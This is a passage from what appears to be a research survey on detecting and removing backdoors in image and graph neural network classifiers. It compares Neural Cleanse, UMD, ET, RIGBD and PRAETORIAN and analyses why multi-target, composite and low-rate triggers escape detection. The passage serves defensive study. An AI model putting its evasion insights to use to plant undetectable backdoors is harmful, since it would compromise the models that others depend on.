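One remedy is to compare each class with the same class in clean models, instead of with the other classes in the suspect model. The defender trains several clean models on the same task, records the trigger size for each class, and flags a class in the suspect model if its trigger is well below that class's clean range. In the invented example with masks of 20 and 75, suppose clean models give the second target masks between 90 and 110. A mask of 75 is then suspicious, regardless of the mask sizes for other classes. The method works with any number of targets, and with only two or three classes.

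Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, provide some supporting evidence from image data. They trained two-class models on six datasets and found that trigger size generally separated targets from clean classes within each dataset. No single threshold worked for all six datasets, partly because larger images need larger masks. A defender would have to recalibrate the threshold for every dataset and probably for every model design.

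One objection to calibration, which Xiang, Xiong and Li point out, is that a defender with enough trusted data to train a good clean model could just use that model. Calibration makes more sense when the defender's own models are good enough for comparison but less accurate than the suspect one, or when the purpose is to check a supplier.

### Scanning again after each repair

Repeated scanning and repair takes less computation, and the example with masks of 20 and 75 shows why it can work. Suppose the defender repairs the flagged class and its mask grows from 20 to 100. The median stays at 100, but the MAD falls from 10 to 5. This raises the remaining target's index from 1.7 to 3.4, so the next scan flags it.

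This depends on the exact mask sizes. If the repaired class had a mask of size 90 instead, the MAD would still be 10 and the second target would again escape detection. Repeated scanning also requires a first detection, so it would not help with the four-target model.

The defender can avoid that problem by repairing every class without waiting for a detection. Wang and colleagues did this on a GTSRB model in which all 43 classes were targets, and the average ASR fell to 2.83 per cent. They also suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the reconstructed triggers by eye. This is reasonable for a coloured square on a traffic sign, but a list of altered node features would be much harder to judge.

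### UMD

UMD searches for groups of triggers that work in the same way. The defender reconstructs a trigger for every pair of source and target classes, then tests it on other pairs. For pairs $a$ and $b$, the transferability $T_{ab}$ is the share of clean images from $b$'s source class that $a$'s trigger sends to $b$'s target class. If both pairs belong to the same backdoor, their reconstructed triggers should resemble the planted one, so each should work on the other pair. A pattern that makes the model classify cats as dogs without a backdoor is unlikely to also make it classify ships as trucks.

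UMD selects a cluster $C$ of pairs whose triggers transfer well to each other but poorly to pairs outside it. It then tests whether the triggers in the cluster are unusually small. If $z_a$ is the trigger size for pair $a$, the score is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{median}_{a\in C}(1/z_a)-M_{\text{out}}}{1.4826\times \mathrm{MAD}_{\text{out}}},$$

where $M_{\text{out}}$ and $\mathrm{MAD}_{\text{out}}$ are the median and MAD of $1/z$ for the pairs outside the cluster. Leaving the suspects out of the comparison prevents them from hiding each other. A simplified version of this step, using sizes directly, would have rescued the example with four targets. The three clean masks of 100, 105 and 110 have a median of 105 and a MAD of 5, so the targets would score between 9.4 and 11.5.

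The threshold for $r$ rises with the number of pairs outside the cluster, because the more ordinary scores there are, the more likely the largest is to be high by chance. With 80 such pairs and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the threshold is about 3.2.

Xiang, Xiong and Li tested UMD on three image datasets, mostly against All-to-X attacks. The table shows the percentage of models that each detector judged correctly. In the last two columns, each class has a different class as its target.

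| Dataset | Clean: Neural Cleanse | Clean: UMD | One target: Neural Cleanse | One target: UMD | Every class a target: Neural Cleanse | Every class a target: UMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 90 | 55 | 90 | 30 | 95 |
| GTSRB | 90 | 90 | 85 | 95 | 35 | 100 |
| Imagenette | 90 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 15 | 100 |

The comparison favours UMD somewhat. Many of the attacks used a faint cross over the whole image, which Neural Cleanse was not designed to find. UMD ran one search for faint patterns and another for patches. K-Arm, the faster relative of Neural Cleanse, also did much better, with average accuracies of 74 to 87 per cent across the attacks on each dataset. Its threshold was set using known clean models, so this result also supports calibrating thresholds on such models.

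UMD sometimes detected an attack without finding all of it. On Imagenette with every class a target, it flagged all the backdoored models but identified only 65 per cent of the attacked pairs on average. Xiang, Xiong and Li think natural shortcuts are the likely reason. The result supports the idea that searches can end at the wrong trigger, although the attack was not One-to-N.

The basic version of UMD allows each source class only one target, whereas a One-to-N attack can send the same source to several. Xiang, Xiong and Li dealt with this by selecting several clusters in turn. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models, each with three separate patch triggers that had different targets, and used UMD to select five clusters per model. It correctly identified 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly flagged two clusters. This is the best evidence that a detector can find nearly all the targets in a model,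 though the test used separate triggers rather than one trigger with several values.

The detected pairs can also be used to repair a model. Xiang, Xiong and Li unlearned the triggers for the pairs UMD had detected in All-to-X attacks on CIFAR-10, which reduced the average attack success rate to 11.2 per cent or less and clean accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

### Testing each class alone

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis detect backdoors without comparing classes. In a two-class model, their detector finds the smallest change that alters the prediction for one clean image, then tries the same change on other images from that class. The expected transferability (ET) is the average share of those images on which the change works. ET is high in a backdoored model because one trigger works on almost every image, while in a clean model the smallest change for one image often fails on another.

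For two random images from a class, let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, exactly one of the two changes transfers, so

$$\mathrm{ET}=P_{\text{both}}+\tfrac12\,(1-P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}}).$$

ET is above one half exactly when mutual success is more common than mutual failure. The detector therefore uses one half as its threshold for every dataset and flags the class that the changes lead to.

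In 170 of the two-class image models, each class was the target of its own trigger, and the detector found both targets in 163 of these models. On 145 clean models, it raised no false alarms when searching for faint patterns and 14 when searching for patches. Neural Cleanse's index could not have flagged a class in any of these two-class models.

To use ET with more than two classes, the defender treats every class except the candidate target as one large source class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tried this on nine image models attacked with one, two or three targets. Each attacked model's highest ET was between 0.65 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.27 in three clean models. For this experiment they report only the highest ET for each model, so the results don't show whether ET found every target.

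### Which remedies suit graphs

UMD's comparison needs many clean pairs of source and target classes. Cora has 42 pairs, which may be enough, but PubMed has only six, and a One-to-N attack with two targets would affect four of them, leaving two for the comparison. OGB-arxiv has too many pairs, since its 40 classes would require 1,560 searches.

ET does not depend on the number of classes and would be easy to try on node classification. The defender could find a trigger node that changes the prediction for one victim and attach it to others. But triggers may transfer well even in a clean GNN, as Chen and colleagues' trigger nodes did.

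A linear model with two classes shows how this could affect the threshold. The smallest change points in the same direction for every input, and only its length varies. A change just long enough for a difficult input also works on an easier one, but a change just long enough for the easier input fails on the difficult one. Exactly one of the two changes therefore transfers for every pair of inputs, so ET is one half. A clean GCN that behaves almost linearly would have an ET right at the threshold, and small errors in the search could push it over.

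Calibration on clean models looks like the best starting point for graphs. The defender would learn how small reconstructed triggers are in a clean GNN, which neither the outlier test nor a fixed threshold can show. Choosing weights for links and features would also be less of a problem, because the defender uses the same weights for the suspect and clean models. GNNs for datasets like Cora and PubMed are small enough that training many clean ones is practical. For repair, the defender could keep scanning until every class is back in its clean range, instead of stopping when the outlier test flags nothing.

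## What is known about low-rate N-to-One attacks

An N-to-One attack has only one target class, so no other targets can lower the outlier test's cutoff and keep that class from being flagged. The difficulty is in the earlier search for the trigger, because gradient descent may never find the full combination if the trigger's parts do nothing until all of them are present. Neural Cleanse has missed N-to-One attacks on images, but the experiments don't rule out several other explanations, and none of the detection scores was measured on graphs.

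### A trigger that needs all its parts

Suppose a trigger has three parts, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure how far each part is present, from 0 to 1. A single unit in the model could recognise the complete trigger by computing

$$h=\max(0,\;a+b+c-2).$$

When all three parts are fully present, $h$ is 1 and raises the target class's score. When one part is missing, the total is at most 2, so $h$ is 0 and the prediction stays the same.

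This also blocks gradient descent. When $a$, $b$ and $c$ total less than 2, a small change in any of them leaves $h$ at 0, so the gradient through $h$ is zero. A search that starts with 0.1 of each part therefore gets a signal only from the target class's ordinary features, and follows those.

The size penalty makes the trigger harder to recover because, while $h$ is 0, only the penalty changes the three parts, and it shrinks them. Even once found, the complete trigger incurs a large penalty. Reaching $h=0.8$ takes a total size of 2.8, whereas a One-to-One backdoor with the unit $\max(0,a)$ needs only 0.8.

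Restarting the search from random values can help if there are few parts. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ each start at a random value between 0 and 1, the chance that their total exceeds 2 is one in six. For $N$ parts and a unit that subtracts $N-1$, the chance is $1/N!$, or 1 in 720 for six parts. Twenty restarts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one useful start with three parts, but only 3 per cent with six. Even these odds assume that the defender already knows which pixels or features make up the parts.

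Real models rarely respond only to the complete trigger. Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A4O*, built a three-part image trigger and observed that a model trained on complete triggers may learn to rely on just one part. To discourage this, they added training images that contained a single part and kept their correct labels. A single part still activated the backdoor about 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Such partial responses can guide a search for the full trigger.

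In a graph, the number of links a victim has can also break the rule. Suppose each part is a trigger node linked only to the victim, and a GCN's backdoor activates when the trigger nodes' combined weight in the victim's sum exceeds 0.7. For a victim with three ordinary neighbours, two trigger nodes have a combined weight of 0.58 and three have 0.80, so the backdoor needs all three. For a victim with nine ordinary neighbours, three trigger nodes reach only 0.59, so the attack fails. For a victim with one ordinary neighbour, two trigger nodes reach 0.71, so the backdoor activates without the third. A larger model might learn to compensate, but a test of incomplete triggers on graphs should include victims with few links and victims with many.

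### What the poisoning rate changes

Trigger reconstruction uses only the trained model, so the poisoning rate affects the result only by changing how strongly the model learns the backdoor. If training with poisoning rates of 1 and 5 per cent produced the same model, the search would return the same trigger.

A lower poisoning rate directly leaves less evidence for detectors that inspect the training data. In the set of 438 Bitcoin graphs described earlier, a rate of 5 per cent poisons 22 graphs and a rate of 1 per cent poisons four. A detector that needs a minimum number of examples of a pattern can fail at the lower rate even if the backdoor works well.

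A lower rate can also weaken the attack itself. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten kinds of image trigger in the same CIFAR-10 training set. At a total poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the triggers mostly coexisted with high ASRs, but at 0.2 per cent their success varied. At the lower rate, with the poisoned images divided equally, each trigger appears in only about ten of the 50,000 training images.

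Researchers should report detection and attack success rate at the same poisoning rate, because an attack that escapes detection at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent and succeeds at 5 per cent may not do both at any single rate.

Evidence on the effect of the rate comes mainly from attacks with a single trigger. GCleaner, for example, worked better at higher rates, but *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the rate had little effect on how easily a defender could counter a blended image trigger. Unlike trigger reconstruction, the defence in that study needs a triggered input, because it estimates which of the input's pixels influenced the prediction.

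### Tests against Neural Cleanse

Two image attacks provide the main evidence on N-to-One triggers. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, from the group that introduced N-to-One attacks, uses a short hidden binary message as the trigger in each colour channel. A4O, by Vu and colleagues, combines slight warping, faint noise and sharpening.

The table gives ASRs in per cent. The threshold for the index is again 2.

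| Attack and dataset | Parts | Poisoning rate | ASR, all parts | ASR, one part | Highest Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-channel, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 3% | 90.2 | 24–25 | 0.81 |
| Multi-channel, ten classes of TinyImageNet | 3 | 3% | 89.5 | 23–24 | 1.52 |
| Multi-channel, CIFAR-10 | 2 | Not stated | 86.7 | 14–15 | Not tested |
| Multi-channel, CIFAR-10, longer message | 3 | 1% | 22.8 | 12.8 | Not tested |
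| Multi-channel, CIFAR-10, longer message | 3 | 3% | 80.6 | 39.4 | Not tested |
| Multi-channel, CIFAR-10, longer message | 3 | 5% | 98.2 | 70.6 | Not tested |
| A4O, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 10%, plus 5% for each single part with correct labels | 99.96 | About 20–40 | Below 2 |
| A4O, CelebA (faces) | 3 | 10%, plus 5% for each single part with correct labels | 99.8 | About 20–40 | Below 2 |

The multi-channel attack has the lower rates, but it does not train the model to require all three parts of the trigger. For each selected image, the attacker makes three copies, puts the trigger in a different channel of each, and labels all three with the target class. This trains the model to predict the target class from any one part. The training data never include the complete trigger, or an incomplete one with the correct label.

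This can still resemble an N-to-One attack if the parts' effects on the target's score add up. Suppose the true class leads the target by 4 points and each part adds $w$ points to the target's score. With $w=1$, even three parts add too little to change the prediction. With $w=1.5$, three parts add 4.5 points and change it, while two add only 3. With $w=5$, one part is enough. If a higher poisoning rate increases $w$, the attack should fail at low rates, need several parts at intermediate rates, and need only one at high rates.

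With the longer message, a single part worked 12.8 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent and 70.6 per cent of the time at 5 per cent. In this attack, the low rate keeps the individual parts from working reliably. The researchers chose 3 per cent as a compromise.

In this additive model, unlike in the unit $h$, every part helps from the start, so gradient descent starts with a nonzero gradient. A zero gradient is therefore an unlikely reason for Neural Cleanse to miss the multi-channel attack.

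The detector missed the attack. The highest index on CIFAR-10 was 0.81, compared with 1.32 for a clean model, so no class stood out in either direction. A highest index of 0.81 is close to the minimum possible value of 0.67, because at least half of the classes must lie one MAD or more from the median.

The trigger's form alone may explain this. The attack divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and hides the message in blocks chosen by the strength of those patterns. The resulting changes are faint and vary between images, while Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that stays the same.

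On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse also missed the version with a separate target for each channel, where each part of the trigger works alone, with a highest anomaly index of 1.65. This suggests that requiring every part was not essential to escaping detection, although three targets among ten classes might also have partly made one another harder to detect.

On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse came close to partly detecting the version with three targets. It flagged classes 0, 2 and 7, when the real targets were 0, 1 and 2. An attacker could still have used class 1, the target it missed. This single result is weak evidence that the search found two of the backdoors, because the reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the planted ones, and three classes picked at random would include at least two of the targets 18 per cent of the time.

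### A4O and a newer reconstruction method

A4O tests more directly whether the trigger needs all its parts, because its training data include correctly labelled images that contain only a single part. But it is not a low-rate attack, since the attacker alters a quarter of the training images on CIFAR-10. The complete trigger appears in 10 per cent of the images and the three single parts in another 15 per cent.

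Vu and colleagues attribute Neural Cleanse's failure to their triggers, warping and sharpening, which do not resemble a patch. They left TinyImageNet out of this test because Neural Cleanse also flagged a clean model on that dataset. They trained some models without the single-part examples, but report testing them only against a defence that inspects inputs. Running Neural Cleanse on those models would have shown whether the examples made the backdoor harder to reconstruct.

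A newer method, BTI-DBF, had more success. It identifies the internal features that the model uses for clean images, then trains a generator to change the other features while mostly preserving the clean-image features. The defender uses the generated triggers to repair the model. In one version of the test, this reduced A4O's ASR from 99.8 to 9.0 per cent on CelebA and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Reconstruction can therefore work against a trigger that needs several parts.

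The repair reduced clean accuracy more on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 1.8 per cent, but clean accuracy dropped from 94.7 to 79.4 per cent. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell from 58.9 to 16.1 per cent, so the repair may have removed the backdoor by damaging the whole model. Vu and colleagues count these results as a success for their attack, which is reasonable only if the defender cannot accept the lost accuracy.

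### Evidence on graphs

The only N-to-One result for GNNs is in the poster *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. Its abstract describes the experiments as "initial" and mentions no test against a defence. Xu's thesis, from the following year, has chapters on other graph backdoors and on watermarking, but none on N-to-One attacks.

In *Unveiling the Threat*, Xu, Koffas and Picek (2024) studied distributed backdoor attacks on graph neural networks, which also divide the trigger. These attacks target federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each malicious participant plants one part of a larger trigger. They varied the trigger size and the poisoning intensity, and found that neither of two defences could remove the backdoor without affecting the model's original task. But dividing a trigger between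 participants does not by itself teach the model to ignore an incomplete one, and the finding concerns removal rather than detection.

None of the detection scores for N-to-One attacks were measured on graph data. No N-to-One experiment covered here tests trigger reconstruction at several poisoning rates with everything else fixed. The multi-channel experiments vary the poisoning rate but report only the attack success rate (ASR).

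The original N-to-One paper on images adds little to this comparison. In a table of earlier work, Li and colleagues describe its defence tests as "Basic" and give no scores. The table is also an unreliable guide to what researchers have tried, because it lists the multi-channel attack as having no defence tests, although the 2022 paper on that attack includes a test against Neural Cleanse.

General reviews make broader claims. *SoK* (2023) lists multiple triggers and large triggers among the ways to bypass Neural Cleanse, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that reconstruction has significant difficulty with composite triggers. Neither claim explains why these triggers are hard to find.

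### Rival explanations for a missed detection

Having several triggers in a model can make detection harder even if they don't depend on each other. Li and colleagues found that four detectors struggled with models containing ten triggers, any one of which was enough to activate a backdoor. When all ten led to the same class, the detectors had some success, but none could accurately identify the target. So when a detector misses an N-to-One attack, the reason may not be that its search cannot assemble the parts.

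Size could also matter, since a trigger with $N$ equal parts is $N$ times as large as one part, but it seems unlikely to be the only problem. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse could detect square triggers up to about the area of twelve 4 by 4 pixel squares, so if only total size mattered, it should find a trigger made of three or four such squares.

A weakly learned backdoor better explains the multi-channel results. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a poorly trained trigger may not work on every class. The multi-channel trigger succeeded on about 90 per cent of images, short of the 99 per cent that Neural Cleanse requires. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that an attacker could evade Neural Cleanse on MNIST by giving up 10 to 30 per cent of the attack success rate, or by using a larger trigger. Weak learning cannot explain why A4O escaped detection, because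 its complete trigger worked almost every time.

The search may also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of parts. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on four network designs and two image datasets, using a small trigger that should have been easy to find. Neural Cleanse worked for only one combination of design and dataset. In two others, it flagged the model whether or not it had a backdoor, and in the rest it classified the backdoored models as clean.

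*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck in a local minimum and miss the patches it was designed to find. The search can also find a highly successful trigger for a clean class. On CIFAR-10, one such trigger looked like an aeroplane and made the model predict "airplane". The proposed remedy is to calibrate the search.

Even a well-tuned search can fail if it is designed for the wrong kind of trigger. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that a reconstruction method that works against one attack may not work against another. This is probably the main reason A4O escapes detection, and at least part of the reason the multi-channel attack does.

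### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would use a trigger that the search can represent, such as fixed changes to 12 node features. A dataset with many classes, such as OGB-arxiv, would give the outlier test enough clean classes for comparison. The researchers would train three kinds of model, each with the same single target:

- One-to-One with 4 features
- One-to-One with all 12 features
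- N-to-One with the same 12 features divided into three groups of 4

The N-to-One model's training data would include correctly labelled nodes with one or two of the trigger's feature groups. The One-to-One models would need the same number of correctly labelled nodes with changes to unrelated features, so that all three models were trained on equally altered data. Before running a detector, the researchers would measure the ASR for the complete trigger and for all six incomplete combinations of groups, and keep only N-to-One models that mostly ignored the incomplete ones.

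To compare One-to-One and N-to-One attacks, researchers would repeat the training at several poisoning rates and compare models with similar attack success rates (ASRs). Matching only the poisoning rate would not be enough, because a model may learn a One-to-One trigger more easily than an N-to-One trigger. Comparing models with the same ASR but different poisoning rates would also show whether the poisoning rate has any effect beyond changing the ASR.

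After each missed detection, the researchers would calculate the planted trigger's score on the search objective, which combines classification loss and a size penalty. If the planted trigger scored better than the reconstructed one, the optimiser had failed to find a better solution. If it scored worse, the problem was the objective, and more computation would not help. They would also restart the search from the planted trigger and from many random positions.

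| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The trigger needs all its parts | At equal size and ASR, the search finds One-to-One triggers but misses N-to-One triggers unless it starts near the planted one |
| The trigger is too large | The search finds the 4-feature trigger but misses both 12-feature triggers, even when it starts from the planted ones |
| The model learned the backdoor weakly | Detection improves as ASR rises, for One-to-One and N-to-One alike |
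| The search is poorly tuned | The search misses even the 4-feature trigger, but finds it with other settings or more restarts |

More than one explanation could be true, since an N-to-One trigger might be both harder to assemble and more weakly learned. The researchers would therefore need enough models to estimate each effect separately. They would also need clean models trained with the same correctly labelled altered nodes, to check that more restarts do not just produce more false alarms.

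## Finding triggers in the training data instead of reconstructing them

A defender who holds the poisoned training data usually has the real trigger already and only needs to find it. Unlike reconstruction, this does not require comparing trigger sizes between classes or assembling an N-to-One trigger from its parts. The hard part is picking out a few altered graphs or nodes among thousands of clean ones.

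According to *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, an early method that searched for unusually dense subgraphs had a detection rate of at most 0.13. Later methods train a model on the suspect data and examine what its predictions depend on.

### Explanation-based detectors for graph classification

Several detectors from 2022 to 2024 used explanation tools. GNNExplainer, which GCleaner uses to position its triggers, searches for a small subgraph that preserves the model's prediction. In a triggered graph, that subgraph should be the trigger. Jiang and Li (2022) based a score on the idea that a trigger matters more to the prediction than the most important part of a clean graph. XGBD (2023) gave the model only the explanatory subgraph and measured the loss, since a trigger alone should be enough to produce the target class.

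*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* computes an explainability score from class probabilities. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the whole graph, $p_{-S}$ its probabilities after the defender removes the explanatory subgraph $S$, and $p_S$ its probabilities for $S$ alone. If $d(\cdot,y)$ is the distance from the graph's recorded label, the score is

$$\mathrm{ES}=\big|d(p,y)-d(p_{-S},y)\big|-\big|d(p,y)-d(p_S,y)\big|.$$

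In an invented two-class example, the model gives a triggered graph's recorded label a probability of 0.95. The probability drops to 0.10 without the trigger and is 0.90 for the trigger alone, so the score is 1.13. A clean graph's label also has a probability of 0.95, but this drops to 0.70 without the explanatory subgraph and is 0.60 for the subgraph alone, so the score is −0.14.

An N-to-One trigger could make this score unreliable if the explainer finds only some of its parts. If it finds two of three parts, removing them deactivates the backdoor, but so does keeping only those two. If the probability is 0.10 in both cases, the score is 0, much closer to the clean graph's score. This is an untested inference from the formula.

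Explanatory subgraphs turned out to be poor evidence by themselves. One from the protein dataset PROTEINS mixed trigger nodes with ordinary ones, and one from the DBLP dataset left out most of the trigger's links. The 2024 paper therefore combines seven metrics. They include the explainability score, the model's confidence in its prediction for the explanatory subgraph, and how well connected that subgraph's nodes are in the original graph. Others draw on the graph's geometry and on how the explainer's loss changes during its search.

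The paper measures performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged graphs that have a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered graphs that the detector flags). The best F1 was 0.911 for random triggers, 0.846 for triggers built from common link patterns and 0.859 for triggers designed to evade the detector. In the Bitcoin example with 22 poisoned graphs, finding 20 of them and wrongly flagging two clean ones would give an F1 of 0.909.

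The paper criticises both XGBD and Jiang and Li for relying heavily on accuracy, which can hide missed triggers. If 5 per cent of graphs are poisoned, a detector that flags nothing is 95 per cent accurate, but its recall is zero.

DMGNN (2024) used a related approach, counterfactual search, to find triggers. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a graph that would switch the model's prediction. Removing the trigger from a triggered graph should be such a change.

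None of these ideas requires a single target class, because the defender can score each graph separately, whatever its label. But the threat model in the 2024 paper has only one target label, so its results do not show how well the seven metrics work against several targets. BadImplant, which plants several triggers in graph classifiers, was tested against smoothing and pruning, neither of which searches the training graphs.

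### Random edge dropping

For node classification, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, presented RIGBD. It looks for victims whose predictions change sharply when they lose some of their links. The defender trains a GNN on the poisoned graph, then removes each link with probability $\beta$ and records the new predictions. After $K$ rounds, each starting from the original graph, node $i$ has the score

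$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\,p_i^{k}\big),$$

where $p_i$ contains the original class probabilities and $p_i^k$ those in round $k$. The KL divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart.

With the usual settings of $\beta=0.5$ and $K=20$, a single link between trigger and victim disappears in about ten of the 20 rounds. If there are two links, both disappear together in about five rounds, and the chance that this never happens is 0.3 per cent. Removing only one link per round would never cut off a two-link trigger completely.

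For this test, the GNN leaves out each node's own features. Otherwise, losing neighbours would give those features more weight, and even a clean node's prediction could shift. When the model uses only neighbours, random removal leaves their expected contribution unchanged. On Cora, clean nodes with one to three links had average scores of 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 12.7 for victims. The gap was smaller on Texas, a network where linked nodes often belong to different classes, with average scores of 0.7 to 1.5 for clean nodes and 4.1 for victims.

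RIGBD assumes a single target when it turns scores into a list of victims. It takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class, then goes down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels. With one target, most of the top nodes share that label, so the list can be long. With two equally common targets in random order, the list would contain only about five nodes on average, regardless of the number of victims.

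The repair step relies on the same assumption. It trains a new model to be less confident in the supposed target class for every node on the list. If the list includes victims of a second target, the model learns to avoid the first target's label on those nodes, but this doesn't weaken the link between the second trigger and its target.

Zhang and colleagues reported that RIGBD kept ASRs below 0.4 per cent against three attacks on six datasets. One of the attacks was DPGBA, published in 2024, which trains its triggers to resemble ordinary parts of the graph. Later tests against DPGBA on Cora found higher ASRs. With 40 victims, Pan and colleagues measured 12.4 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' main test. With ten victims, Yang and colleagues measured 75.5 per cent, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 0.05 per cent.

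Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to RIGBD's sensitivity to attack strength. In one UGBA test, reducing the number of victims from 40 to ten and changing a pruning setting raised the remaining ASR from 0.44 to 92.44 per cent. But the RIGBD designers' own result with ten victims shows that a small number of victims alone doesn't explain the failure. Differences in how each group tuned the attack or the defence probably matter too.

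RIGBD's repair can work even when detection is poor. In one test on OGB-arxiv, the defender found only 17.4 per cent of the victims, yet training the model against them cut the attack success rate to 1.86 per cent. Removing those victims' triggers instead left the rate at about 80 per cent.

Even removing every trigger from the training data may not stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora without any DPGBA triggers and found that the triggers still succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for random guessing among seven classes. Such triggers look like typical neighbours of the target class, so a clean model also responds to them.

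### PRAETORIAN's two scores

PRAETORIAN, which Yang and colleagues presented in May 2026, looks for trigger nodes as well as victims. It is based on the observation that a trigger has to influence its victim strongly. The influence can come from individual nodes or from several nodes acting together, so PRAETORIAN gives each node two scores.

The internal-correlation score measures how easily a model can predict a node's features from its surroundings. The defender trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, on the whole graph while hiding the features of randomly chosen nodes. If $x_i$ contains a node's real features and $x_i'$ the reconstruction, the score is

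$$S_{\text{int}}(i)=\frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_i')\big)^{3}}.$$

Nodes in the same trigger often form a distinctive pattern, so the others help predict the hidden one. The power of 3 exaggerates differences between reconstructions. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 1,000, while a similarity of 0.5 gives only 8.

The outlier detector used against EUMC removes nodes that are hard to reconstruct. It did little against DPGBA in these tests, leaving an average ASR of about 93 per cent, because DPGBA's triggers are designed not to look like outliers. PRAETORIAN instead exploits how predictable those triggers are.

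The external-influence score measures how much a node affects its neighbours' predictions. The defender trains a classifier on the poisoned graph, hides one node's features and compares the neighbours' class probabilities before and after:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i)=\text{average of }\;\mathrm{KL}(p_j,q_j)+\mathrm{JS}(p_j,q_j)\;\text{ over all neighbours } j \text{ of node } i.$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are neighbour $j$'s probabilities before and after the change, and JS is a symmetric, bounded variant of KL.

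Each score misses some attacks that the other catches. Against GTA on OGB-arxiv, using internal correlation alone left an attack success rate of 96 per cent, while using external influence alone left 0.01 per cent. Against DPGBA on the same dataset, internal correlation alone left 0.02 per cent and external influence alone left 93 per cent. DPGBA's trigger nodes are densely connected, so the others can still activate the backdoor when one is hidden.

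Yang and colleagues justify using two scores by dividing a trigger's total effect on its victim's class scores into two parts:

$$\Delta = E + I.$$

$E$ adds up the individual effects of the trigger nodes, and $I$ is the additional effect of combining them. By the triangle inequality, $E$, $I$ or both must be at least half as large as $\Delta$. PRAETORIAN's scores only approximate these quantities, which take too much computation to calculate when the trigger is unknown. In a test with 1,000 triggers, the external score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the nodes' exact individual effects, and the internal score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the exact combined effects.

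PRAETORIAN adds the two scores with weights that depend on how many victims and trigger nodes each score finds when used alone. Giving the scores equal weight on PubMed raised the remaining ASR for a random-subgraph attack from 0.91 to 8.24 per cent.

### Grouping by label after scoring

High scores mostly belong to trigger nodes, which normally have no label, so PRAETORIAN first passes the scores along links to labelled nodes. It ranks the labelled nodes and looks for the largest gap between neighbouring scores in the top 10 per cent. It keeps the nodes above the gap, then groups them by their recorded labels. Any label with at least five of these nodes becomes a suspected target class.

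Suppose ten victims score between 80 and 98 and the highest clean node scores 31. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the victims' labels are A, B, B, A, A, B, A, B, A and B. RIGBD's stopping rule would keep only the first node, because the next two have a different label. PRAETORIAN places its cutoff between 80 and 31, keeps all ten and finds two groups of five. The labels do not affect this cutoff, so a second target does not reduce the number of victims PRAETORIAN keeps.

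If only one group is large enough, PRAETORIAN switches to a single-target rule. It goes down the whole ranking, collecting nodes with that label, until it reaches three consecutive nodes with other labels. If several groups are large enough, it treats each one separately without extending it.

For each group, the defender looks nearby for trigger nodes that score at least as high as the group's lowest-scoring victim. PRAETORIAN then trains a new classifier on the remaining nodes while teaching it not to give each group's victims and trigger nodes that group's label. Removing the detected nodes without this second step left an average ASR of 66 per cent.

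The largest-gap rule still assumes that victims of different targets have similar scores. In another invented example, victims of target A score about 90, those of target B about 50, and clean nodes at most 30. The largest gap is between A and B, so the defender would find A and miss B. Neural Cleanse can also detect only some of the targets when one needs a larger trigger than another.

### Results against one and several targets

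Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. The table gives ASRs in per cent, averaged over the four datasets. GNNGuard, the best of the earlier defences on average, reduces the influence of neighbours with dissimilar features.

| Attack | No defence | GNNGuard | RIGBD | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 53.9 | 20.9 | 26.2 | 0.3 |
| GTA | 96.5 | 12.6 | 68.7 | 0.2 |
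| UGBA | 96.2 | 54.2 | 47.0 | 1.2 |
| DPGBA | 93.4 | 52.4 | 79.6 | 0.6 |

Over all 16 combinations, PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR from 85.01 to 0.55 per cent, compared with 35.05 per cent for GNNGuard. Its clean accuracy was 0.62 points below that of a model trained on clean data. On average, PRAETORIAN found 95 per cent of victims and 91 per cent of trigger nodes. About 99 per cent of the nodes it flagged as victims or triggers were correctly identified.

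PRAETORIAN raised few false alarms. In five runs on each clean dataset, it flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr and an average of 2.2 on PubMed and 3.2 on OGB-arxiv. It flagged none of the 100 most connected nodes in Cora or PubMed, even though highly connected clean nodes might also be expected to influence their neighbours strongly.

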